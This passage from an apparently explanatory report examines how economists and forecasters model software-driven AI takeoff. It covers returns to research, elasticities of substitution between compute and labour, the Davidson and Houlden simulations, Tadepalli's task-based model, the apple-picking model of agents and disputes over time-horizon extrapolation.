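A late data center opening or a new restriction on chip exports can sometimes take the place of a randomized experiment, because it reduces a laboratory's compute without changing its staff. If λ and the elasticity are both 1, losing half of its experimental compute should slow the laboratory's software progress by 37 percent when compute has a weight of two thirds, and by 21 percent when the weight is one third. The analyst would have to check that the laboratory did not make up the loss with chips that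 usually serve customers. The rapid spread of coding agents is a similar shock to labor, but it does not isolate labor as well, since the agents run on chips that could have run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu used local wages to find variation in labor costs that doesn't depend on a laboratory's research, since a laboratory has to pay more where skilled workers in general earn more. Using only the part of relative prices that local wages predict, they got a σ of 2.77 for research compute and 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. This makes it less likely that reverse causation explains the gap between their two results. We can't tell from these estimates which version is correct, and local wages predict relative prices rather weakly in the near-frontier version.

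Better records of how companies divide their research spending would cost less than any experiment. Cunningham and colleagues name the split among people, data, experiments and AI labor as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could clear up, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making companies report it. With a few years of real figures, modelers would no longer have to assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, though they would still have to assume that laboratories minimize costs.

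Laboratories could also survey the managers who divide compute among research teams. Forethought cites a similar survey, in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. To estimate σ, laboratories could ask managers how many researchers a team would need to keep up its pace with half the compute. With equal weights, it would need 1.7 times as many at σ = 2, twice as many at σ = 1, and 2.1 times as many at σ = 0.9. At σ = 0.5, no number would be enough. Managers could probably recognize that last case, but no one could expect them to tell 2 from 2.1. Surveys could therefore rule out a severe bottleneck today without showing whether a milder one would stop a takeoff later.

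## How conclusions change when returns are near one

Most estimates of r have intervals that include one, the threshold between progress slowing down and speeding up once AI does all the research. Solving the equation over time shows that we can't usefully forecast the distant future until these estimates improve, but that the uncertainty is much less of a problem for forecasting the first few years.

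### Solving the equation over time

Under full automation, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). Let s stand for this exponent, so s = λ − β = β(r − 1). Let A equal 1 at the moment when AI takes over the research, and let g be the growth rate at that moment. Then

(1/A) · dA/dt = g · A^s

Integrating gives the time that software takes to reach a level A, and rearranging gives the level at time t:

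t = (1 − A^(−s)) / (s · g)

A = (1 − s · g · t)^(−1/s)

- If r < 1, s is negative and A grows as a power of time. With β = 1 and r = 0.5, for example, A = (1 + g·t/2)², so software eventually improves only with the square of time.
- If r = 1, the formula becomes ordinary exponential growth, A = e^(g·t).
- If r > 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1/(s·g). With β = 1 and r = 1.5, this happens at 2/g.

The table shows how long 1, 3, 10 and 20 e-folds of progress take when β = 1, in units of 1/g. An e-fold is growth by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

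| r | 2.7-fold gain | 20-fold gain | 22,000-fold gain | 485-million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 295 | 44,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 3.5 | 17.2 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If software improves threefold a year at the start, 1/g is about 11 months. A 22,000-fold gain then takes 15.6 years at r = 0.9, 9.1 years at r = 1 and 5.8 years at r = 1.1. The time falls substantially but smoothly as r passes one. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 shortens it far more than raising r from 0.9 to 1.1.

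The paths separate only with time. After a period of 3/g, software has improved 14-fold at r = 0.9, 20-fold at r = 1 and 35-fold at r = 1.1. After 10/g, the improvement is about 1,000-fold at r = 0.9, 22,000-fold at r = 1 and infinite at r = 1.1. Ord warns that behavior near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI progress are rough. This is a serious problem for predicting how the process ends, but a much smaller one for predicting the first two or three years.

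### The same returns at different speeds

Because s = β(r − 1), two models with the same r but different β can give very different speeds of progress. The next table gives the time for a 22,000-fold gain, again in units of 1/g, for β = 1 and β = 0.25, the median value in Davidson and Houlden's model.

| r | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 295 | 19.9 |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
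| 1.1 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

A lower β keeps growth closer to exponential on both sides of the threshold. For example, r = 1.5 with β = 0.25 gives about the same wait as r = 1.1 with β = 1.

The fastest entry also requires the unusual assumption that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, since λ is 1.5 when β = 1 and r = 1.5. If researchers get in each other's way, λ is at most 1, so β is at most 1/r, or 0.67, and the wait is at least 2.9/g.

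Chan and colleagues use an exponent of 0.39, which is high. Their tenfold rise in pace requires A^0.39 to reach 10, which takes about 8.5 doublings, or a 370-fold improvement. Nine doublings, starting at 4.5 months and shrinking by 24 percent each time, take

4.5 · (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Once the pace has risen tenfold, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the same series continues forever, it adds up to only about 19 months, so A becomes infinite two months after the tenfold point. This follows from the formula, in which the growth rate has always doubled by halfway to the infinite point and reached ten times its initial value by 90 percent of the way there.

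Chan and colleagues ignore shortages of compute and data in this calculation, which biases it toward faster progress. But they cautiously assume that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, even though AI has just replaced the entire human research staff. If automation immediately made software progress eight times faster, the 17 months would shrink to about two.

Davidson and Houlden's median values imply an exponent of 0.05, at which software would have to improve by 20 orders of magnitude before the pace of progress rose tenfold. Both calculations have r above one, but only the first has a feedback loop that adds much speed within a plausible amount of progress.

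### Limits on the acceleration

Growth that is heading for infinity must eventually stop. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best possible performance of silicon chips or neural networks, missing training data, and the limits of intelligence. An explosion could also stall below all of these because of shortcomings in the AI that started it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes work by Jafari and colleagues on when physical limits rule out infinite growth in finite time.

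Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI with people. They use an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. If training the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28, AI could become four orders of magnitude more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person, or between two and six given the uncertainty. They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, since people, for example, see little data relative to the size of their brains and spend only part of their time studying anything relevant to AI research. Their model therefore uses a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the gains would be much bigger than any in the historical record.

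In the differential equation, every improvement feeds back at once, but Ord points out that a laboratory has to build one system before that system can help with the next. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that A can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit before that date.

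In Solomonoff's 1985 model of self-improving computers, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after five doublings. Speed then grows exponentially, doubling every month, or increasing about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers a similar path plausible for AI, in which growth accelerates up to some machine-speed exponential and later plateaus. Training runs are one likely source of delay, since Chan and colleagues note that they can take three months or more. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by improving a model that they have already trained.

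The equation may also overstate how much research can happen at the same time. With any λ above zero, enough researchers could make software improve arbitrarily fast, which Trammell (2026) calls implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. He therefore limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work side by side, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

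If parallelization technology improves as fast as research inputs grow, the usual conclusion holds, and an r above one leads to an explosion. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower. If it lags further, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an explosion therefore still requires an r of at least one, but even an r above one doesn't guarantee it.

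Limits on running research in parallel matter most when returns (r) are near one, as a simplified model shows. Suppose each doubling of software multiplies the amount of research that can usefully run in parallel by 2^κ. If this parallel capacity becomes the scarcer input, acceleration requires κ · r > 1. That means κ has to exceed only 0.5 when r is 2, but 0.91 when r is 1.1. With r at 1.1, acceleration would therefore end if parallel capacity lagged even a little behind software.

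Trammell does not claim that a delay is certain. AIs that do research can start with identical knowledge and share their code and records directly, so replacing people with them could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Each AI could also become more intelligent, which doesn't require more copies. He notes that researchers have barely studied the size of the effect, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

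*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that new insights come from serial thinking, so running more copies of an AI does not produce them faster. On this view, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could still do a year's thinking in a few days. But the simple feedback loop, in which better software supplies more copies, would do little for the most original part of research unless the software also made each copy faster or smarter. The argument is theoretical, but experiments like the one Trammell proposes could test part of it.

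### Putting speed, returns and limits together

Davidson and Houlden's simulations for Forethought include an initial jump in speed, returns that change over time and a ceiling. The simulations start when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labor therefore rises 900-fold at once, while compute stays fixed.

How much this would speed up software progress is uncertain. In Davidson and Houlden's growth equation, 30 times as many researchers raise the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster researchers don't duplicate each other's work. The combined factor is 15, or 5.5 if the extra copies contribute nothing. Five AI researchers in a survey expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times faster. Their average was 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to a factor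 of 10 for software. Other methods gave 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

The simulations draw this speed-up at random, along with the initial r (0.4 to 3.6), the distance to the ceiling and the strength of diminishing returns to parallel labor. r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. An r that starts at 1.2 therefore drops below one after a sixth of the distance, measured in doublings, while an r that starts at 2.4 does so after 58 percent. Higher returns thus make progress accelerate faster and for longer.

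With all the parameters at their medians, nearly all the speed comes from the eightfold jump at the start. The feedback loop then raises the pace by at most about 25 percent before r falls below one, if each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as Davidson and Houlden assume.

They report results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. Fitting that into one year requires an average speed-up of 6, and fitting it into four months requires an average of 18. The last column of the table shows how often the initial speed-up would be enough by itself, if r were exactly one and there were no ceiling.

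| Progress | Time | Odds in the simulations | Odds from the initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over one year, the range chosen for the initial speed-up alone gives almost the same odds as the full model. This is partly a coincidence, because some simulated runs accelerate while others slow down or reach the ceiling, and the effects roughly cancel. Still, the 57 percent depends more on the initial speed-up, which comes from small surveys and a simple formula, than on whether r is 0.9 or 1.1. The returns matter much more over four months, where acceleration doubles the odds of three years' progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years' progress.

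The ceiling matters most for the largest gains. In 40 percent of the simulations, it is less than ten years of progress away, so ten years of progress is impossible whatever the speed-up or value of r. Thirty years of progress in one year would need either a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or a new paradigm that doesn't depend on such gains. Davidson and Houlden think the new paradigm is more likely.

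Two variants of the model test other assumptions. In one, developers have to retrain their AI from scratch and use some of each software improvement to shorten the training runs. This changes the odds by at most two percentage points, but the variant assumes that training time can shrink without limit, whereas Ord expects a floor. The other variant starts with present-day AI and increases the boost from automation over five years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 percent, though this variant also uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

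Software can improve very rapidly for a period without the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues study. Suppose that software improves threefold a year before automation, that automation makes progress eight times faster, and that β is 1. At r = 0.9, progress slows from the first day but remains faster than before automation for eight years, during which software improves a billionfold if the ceiling allows it. At r = 0.5, progress returns to its earlier rate after 19 months, when software has improved 64-fold. For a government preparing for the first years after automation, evidence that distinguishes an r of 0.5 from 0.9 would therefore be more useful than evidence that distinguishes 0.9 from 1.1. Whether r exceeds 1 becomes decisive over longer periods if compute stays fixed and the ceiling is far away, or over a few months if the exponent s is as large as Chan and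 colleagues' figures imply.

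## Choosing the equations before fitting them

The forecasts so far mostly use the same equation with different numbers. Changing the equation can affect a forecast more than changing the numbers, and several equations often fit the historical data about equally well.

The standard equation sums up all research in one quantity, R, so only the total matters. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

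The assumption does little harm when a laboratory's mix of people changes slowly, because headcount still tracks effort. It matters far more under automation, where the same chips run more and more copies of an AI that may be unable to do some parts of the job, however fast it runs.

### Efficiency and capability as separate quantities

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Let H be the share of tasks that only people can do, L the fixed number of human researchers, and N the AI labor that a fixed stock of chips supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents. Better software changes both N and H:

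N = c · A^ε

H = A^(−μ)

A one percent rise in the software level increases the AI labor from the same chips by ε percent (a gain in efficiency) and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent (a gain in capability).

The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution σ below one, so neglecting any task holds back the whole. If AI labor is plentiful and the laboratory assigns its people and chips as well as possible, research effort is

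R = [(1−H)^(1/σ) · N^ρ + H^(1/σ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This resembles the earlier formula for compute and labor, except that the weight shifts from people to AI as H falls. R can't exceed L + N, the total supply of labor, or L / H^(1/(1−σ)), the amount the human researchers could support if AI labor were unlimited. At Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, that second limit is about 6 times L when people must do half of the tasks, and 366 times L when they must do a tenth.

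Suppose efficiency improves quickly but capability hardly at all. AI then does its own tasks at almost no cost, and everyone waits for the people doing the others. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same amount of AI labor spreads over more and more tasks, and a fixed workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both of these:

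efficiency returns = λ · ε / β > 1

capability returns = λ · μ / ((1−σ) · β) > 1

In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether growth speeds up. If σ were one or more, the human-only tasks would no longer be a bottleneck, and only the efficiency condition would matter.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) also builds his model around the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. He applies the model to research of any kind, from cancer treatments to software design.

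### From time horizons to automated work

Nobody can measure ε or μ separately, because the software level has no natural unit. In balanced growth, however, both conditions become ratios of observable growth rates, just as r did:

efficiency returns = g_N / g_R

capability returns = g_H / ((1−σ) · g_R)

Here g_N is the growth of AI labor per chip, and g_H is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. g_H is hard to observe. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company published only totals.

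He estimates g_H from time horizons instead. He assumes that an AI with a time horizon of h hours can do every task that takes a person up to h hours, and no longer task. The human-only share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks longer than h. If that fraction falls as a power of h, a pattern called a Pareto tail, then

H is proportional to h^(−k), so g_H = k · g_h

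where g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the times that skilled people needed for METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon then leaves 2^(−1.31), or 40 percent, of the remaining human work and automates the other 60 percent.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which makes g_h 1.93 a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, so he counts only the 46 percent that he attributes to software, based on the work of Whitfill and colleagues. For g_R he uses the growth of laboratory headcount, 0.86 a year. This gives

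capability returns = (1.31 · 0.458 · 1.93) / (0.39 · 0.86) = 3.45

For efficiency he averages four estimates. The fall in inference prices on difficult science questions (1.17 a year) gets half the weight. The rest goes in equal parts to text prediction (0.99), image recognition (0.92) and the scale-independent part of progress in the retraining experiments (0.09). The average is 0.92, so

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

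On these figures, capability is improving much faster than an explosion requires, and efficiency only just fast enough.

The capability figure depends on a small number of long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured times took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks down to one hour, k drops to 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to 1.37. Research projects can last for months, and these data can't show whether the same power law holds for them. METR also acknowledges that its tasks, unlike real work, are scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope.

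### Why 49 percent is not a probability

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

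Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent, and Tadepalli considers this a more robust result than the 49 percent. (Uncertainty about efficiency progress also accounts for more of the spread than any other input.)

He warns against reading 49 percent as the chance of an explosion. It is the share of draws that produced one, using distributions he chose to span the evidence. He doubts that such noisy data from past AI development could support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right.

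The estimate of efficiency returns is sensitive to reasonable changes in the inputs. Without the estimate of 0.09, average efficiency growth would be 1.08 and the efficiency returns would be 1.26. If research effort grew at 1.15 a year, Ho and Whitfill's figure for staff and compute combined, the returns would be 0.80. The simulation also understates how much the sources disagree, because its range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the 0.09 estimate, one of the four used to produce it.

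The largest omission is experimental compute, so a compute shortage can't stop an explosion in this model. The calibration also omits compute, because it measures research effort by headcount alone.

The model also can't represent research judgment beyond the human level. It would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a cheaper way of doing that task. So Tadepalli still assumes that quantity can make up for quality within each task. He rejects that assumption for research as a whole but finds it easier to accept at the task level.

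Finally, H keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so Tadepalli considers the model unsuited to fully automated research. If people had no essential tasks left, they would no longer cap R. Only the efficiency condition would remain. This is the familiar r > 1, where A measures the efficiency of running AI.

### Improvements that need scale

Most takeoff models assume that capability depends on the product A · T, where A is the software level and T is training compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling T. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they infer the effect of better algorithms from scaling laws for compute. They caution that the two effects can differ if algorithms improve faster at large scale, as the retraining experiments suggest.

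An extreme alternative shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose effective compute is min(A, T) · T, in units where A and T both start at 1. Improving software (A) beyond the level of T then has no effect until training runs get bigger.

| Each year | Growth of A · T | Growth of min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|
| A and T both triple | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| A triples, T stays fixed | 3-fold | none |
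| A stays fixed, T triples | 3-fold | 3-fold |

If software and training compute had always grown together, the two formulas would fit the whole history equally well. But they give opposite forecasts for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed. With A · T, better software keeps producing better AI researchers, while with min(A, T) · T the feedback loop stops at once, however large r was in the past.

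A laboratory that already has more compute than its software can exploit reaches the limit later. If T starts at a thousand times A in these units, software can improve a thousandfold before the limit applies. The size of this reserve can't be inferred from an estimate of r based on past growth.

Some improvements in the retraining experiments depended on scale and others did not, so neither extreme fits, and a realistic equation would need both kinds of software progress. To fit that equation, modelers would need to know how much compute each new method saves at several sizes of training run, which a single trend line for the largest models can't show.

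### Improvements within an agent's reach

AI agents already find improvements that human experts missed, but they haven't replaced those experts. Models usually assume either that AI multiplies what people can do or that it adds more researchers of human quality, and neither assumption describes this situation well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents and human experts to a robot and a person picking apples. The robot works fast and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

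Let p be the share of possible improvements that agents can find. If a laboratory spends x on agents and y on people, the share still undiscovered is

p · e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1−p) · e^(−b·y)

where a and b are the rates at which agents and people find improvements per unit of spending. As an example, suppose that agents can reach half of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do (p = 0.5, a = 10, b = 1).

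| Spending | Left undiscovered by people alone | Left undiscovered by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% |

The agents make faster progress than people at first, then stall. The laboratory does best if it spends the first 0.22 on agents and the rest on people. By the time it switches, the agents have found 89 percent of the improvements they can reach. People then find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per unit of spending as they did before the agents were used. The agents therefore raise the level of software permanently but its growth rate only temporarily.

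The model tracks two numbers, the improvements left within the agents' reach and those left above it. Two algorithms can be equally efficient, with the same A, but leave agents very different room for improvement if people optimized one and agents have already worked through the other. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-optimized algorithm as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the same agent again would not add another week's worth of improvement.

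Some of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, in which 77 successive records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method people devised for the contest, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers have since used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two contributions from AI systems used standard programming techniques and cut the time by 1.2 and 0.9 percent. The comparison is tilted toward people because Muon arrived early, when there were more improvements left to find.

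In another case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code he had already tuned by hand. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them together cut training time by 11 percent. He considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking. These examples show that agents can advance the frontier and that much of their work is shallow. The evidence that they then run out of improvements is weaker and is mostly users' impressions.

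According to Cunningham and Shetty, progress can still feed on itself if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to make the next generation's horizon more than double. This depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty describe their model of this loop as a proof of concept. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labor as abundant, so it leaves out the efficiency condition.

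Cunningham and colleagues describe a related pattern they call a growth spurt. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times as efficient cuts the total compute by 49.5 percent, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. During the spurt, the growth rate could rise just as it would at the start of an explosion. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can only get twice as fast.

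Aggregate data might never show that progress comes in steps. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth even if each model quickly exhausts the improvements it can find, because companies release new models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to refine. An economist who fitted the standard law of motion to that smooth curve could mistake a series of one-time gains for a permanent acceleration.

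### Curves that reach infinity

Time horizons present a similar choice between curves. METR's own extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also used a steeper curve in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario of April 2025. On that curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

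4.5 · (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. An AI with a time horizon of 15 minutes would reach one working month (167 hours) after about 28 months. An AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would reach it in under 45 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, they would take about 42 and 203 months, respectively.

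A physicist who examined the forecast in detail objected that it had neither a good theoretical reason for this curve nor data that singled it out. The physicist fitted two steepening curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points and could hardly tell the fits apart. Yet one curve gave an infinite time horizon before 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030.

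A separate part of the forecast modeled how much AI speeds up AI research. When extended back to earlier years, it implied that research was 66 percent faster in early 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the speedup from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent.

The forecasters accepted several corrections and paid the critic a bounty. They still considered it a serious possibility that AI could take over all coding by 2027, and they challenged others to build a better model. They still prefer a steepening curve in their December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon should become infinite.

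That argument supports a steep rise at some point, but it doesn't show that the rise has begun or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. It also depends on how a time horizon is defined. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person. An AI that beat everyone at year-long projects but failed most of them would still have a finite time horizon. The authors acknowledge that the question is confusing, and their model lets users choose a plain exponential instead. One user who did so got full automation of coding in 2042, compared with about 2032 in the authors' forecast.

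The shorter doubling time since 2023 (131 days, against 196 for 2019 to 2025 as a whole) is consistent with both sides of the dispute. The data could come from a curve that keeps steepening or from a single switch to a faster exponential, perhaps when developers began training models to act as agents.

The update shows how much a model's form can affect its forecast. The forecast for full automation of coding moved from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032. According to the update, this was due more to better modeling, chiefly of how AI speeds up research before full automation, than to new data.

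### Tests for choosing a form

Modelers can ask how well an equation predicts data that they didn't use to fit it. Holding back the last few years is the obvious way, but it only helps if the candidate equations disagree about those years. Experiments can create conditions under which they do disagree:

- For scale dependence, a laboratory can train models with its newest methods at the compute budgets of five years ago. If capability depends on A · T, the methods save the same proportion of compute as they do today. With min(A, T) · T, they save nothing.
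- For the apple-picking model, it can run the same agent twice on the same code. Under the standard law of motion with β = 1, a first gain of 11 percent lowers the next one by only about a tenth. In the example above, a second run at a cost of 0.2 finds only 14 percent as much as the first.
- For the single-quantity assumption, it can give one research problem to a few copies of its best model and to ever larger groups of an older one. If the older model's results level off below those of the newer one, numbers can't replace quality.

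An equation can fit past data well and still give absurd results at extreme values. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ = 2.58 between labor and research compute implies, with equal weights, that a laboratory that lost all its research compute would keep 0.5^(1/0.61), or about 32 percent, of its research effort. That is hard to believe in a field where researchers learn mainly from experiments. The formula may still work near the mix of staff and chips that laboratories have actually used, but a takeoff would multiply AI labor many times over on the same chips, far outside that range. The steepening time-horizon curve has the same problem, since its forecasts are fast largely because the curve approaches infinity.

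It also helps if each parameter corresponds to something people can measure. Tadepalli's model does fairly well here, because its central quantities are prices, headcounts, time horizons and the spread of task lengths. A better survey of how long research tasks take would directly improve the estimate of k. In the apple-picking model, p is how far agents get before they stall, which a laboratory could observe.

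The 10 percent in the steepening curve began as a judgment, and estimating it precisely from data would require many more doublings. AI Futures says that only some of its model's parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. How quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments, is among the hardest to measure, yet AI Futures expects research taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. Its model includes the superhuman judgment that Tadepalli's omits, but there is far less data to calibrate it.

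## Why published models reach different calibrations

Modelers who start from much the same law of motion have put the automation of the work they study anywhere from 2029 to 2040. Five models cover most of that range. Their dates differ partly because some are for when AI could do all cognitive work, and others are for when it could do all coding or nearly all AI research. They also differ partly because the modelers chose different equations and numbers. None of the five models has all its parameters estimated from data, and several values were carried over from one model to the next, so agreement between two models is often weak evidence.

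### Measuring the distance to the human brain

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy assumes that AI can do more tasks as effective compute (training compute times the software level) rises. His central estimate is that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations. This estimate, like Cotra's forecast, relies on a comparison with the human brain.

In the Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) version of his report, Davidson explains why he starts takeoff when AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could take AI past 5 percent, and AI might already have transformed the economy by 50 percent. He guesses that going from 20 to 100 percent takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

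Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the feedback loops that speed up this growth. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts more investment and accelerates research on chips and software. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has separate production functions for goods, hardware research and software research, each with a constant elasticity of substitution. Davidson estimated an r of 5.2 for hardware from graphics chips released between 2006 and 2022. For software, he halved a figure of 2.5 to get 1.25.

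Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change these values and shows the results of 10,000 random draws. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarized the main result as AI going from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent in about three years, then becoming significantly superhuman within another year. Effective compute must grow about 22-fold a year to cross four orders of magnitude in three years. With Davidson's original settings, AI becomes able to do every task in 2040.

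Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar account of AI inside a model of the world economy. Its target for full automation is 10^36.5 operations, also from Cotra. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. The cost of expanding the chip supply rises steeply with the speed of expansion, and 30 percent of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

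The largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025. Running a finished model for longer can replace some training, but this is worth at most a factor of 10^2.5 in training compute. Effective training compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 10^34 / (5 × 10^25), or 200 million, before AI can do every task. With the default parameters, it reaches that level in 2034, which requires it to grow seven- to eightfold a year.

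Epoch AI caps software improvement at 10,000-fold, so more and better chips have to provide the remaining factor of 20,000 in that growth. The documentation gives the cap as 100,000 in another place. The cap is a judgment between very different estimates. A comparison with human learning suggests room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, and a rough calculation for image recognition suggests 10. Repeating the progress made since 2014 would give about four orders of magnitude.

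The returns to software research also mean something different in *GATE*. It takes λ = 0.4 from the chess study by Erdil and colleagues and combines it with r = 1.25, a rounded figure for several kinds of software, which gives β = 0.32. (The chess estimate of r was below one.) But *GATE* measures research effort in dollars, and Epoch AI assumes that one percent more spending buys only 0.35 percent more research labor. The exponent on spending is therefore 0.4 · 0.35 = 0.14, and the returns to spending are 0.14/0.32, or 0.44. Software initially doubles every year, and sustaining that rate would require research spending to grow fivefold a year, even without the cap.

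AI never appears as a researcher in these equations. It speeds up software research only by making the economy richer and further investment more attractive. The threshold of r = 1 doesn't apply because the equations have no loop from better software to more AI researchers.

### Measuring progress from current AI

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of comparing AI with the brain. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, and uses a guess for the time horizon this would require. The time horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date, so slower chip purchases slow its growth and faster research speeds it up.

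In the next stage, AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher. AI can then do all AI research, and the last stage goes from that point to superintelligence. Automating coding only makes it faster to carry out experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. As a project runs short of experimental compute, further gains in coding matter less and taste matters more.

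The authors define a test for whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration. They hold compute and coding ability fixed and ask how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes. Let b be the length of one doubling divided by the length of the one before. In the standard feedback loop, the contribution of research effort to speed is proportional to A^λ, so it doubles whenever software doubles 1/λ times. Working through the law of motion gives

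b = 2^(1/r − 1), so r = 1 / (1 + log₂ b)

In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of 0.79. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent, b, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, is below 0.7, which corresponds to an r above 2.1. These values depend on how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the authors estimated from how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures. They are guessing that research taste will improve at a similar pace.

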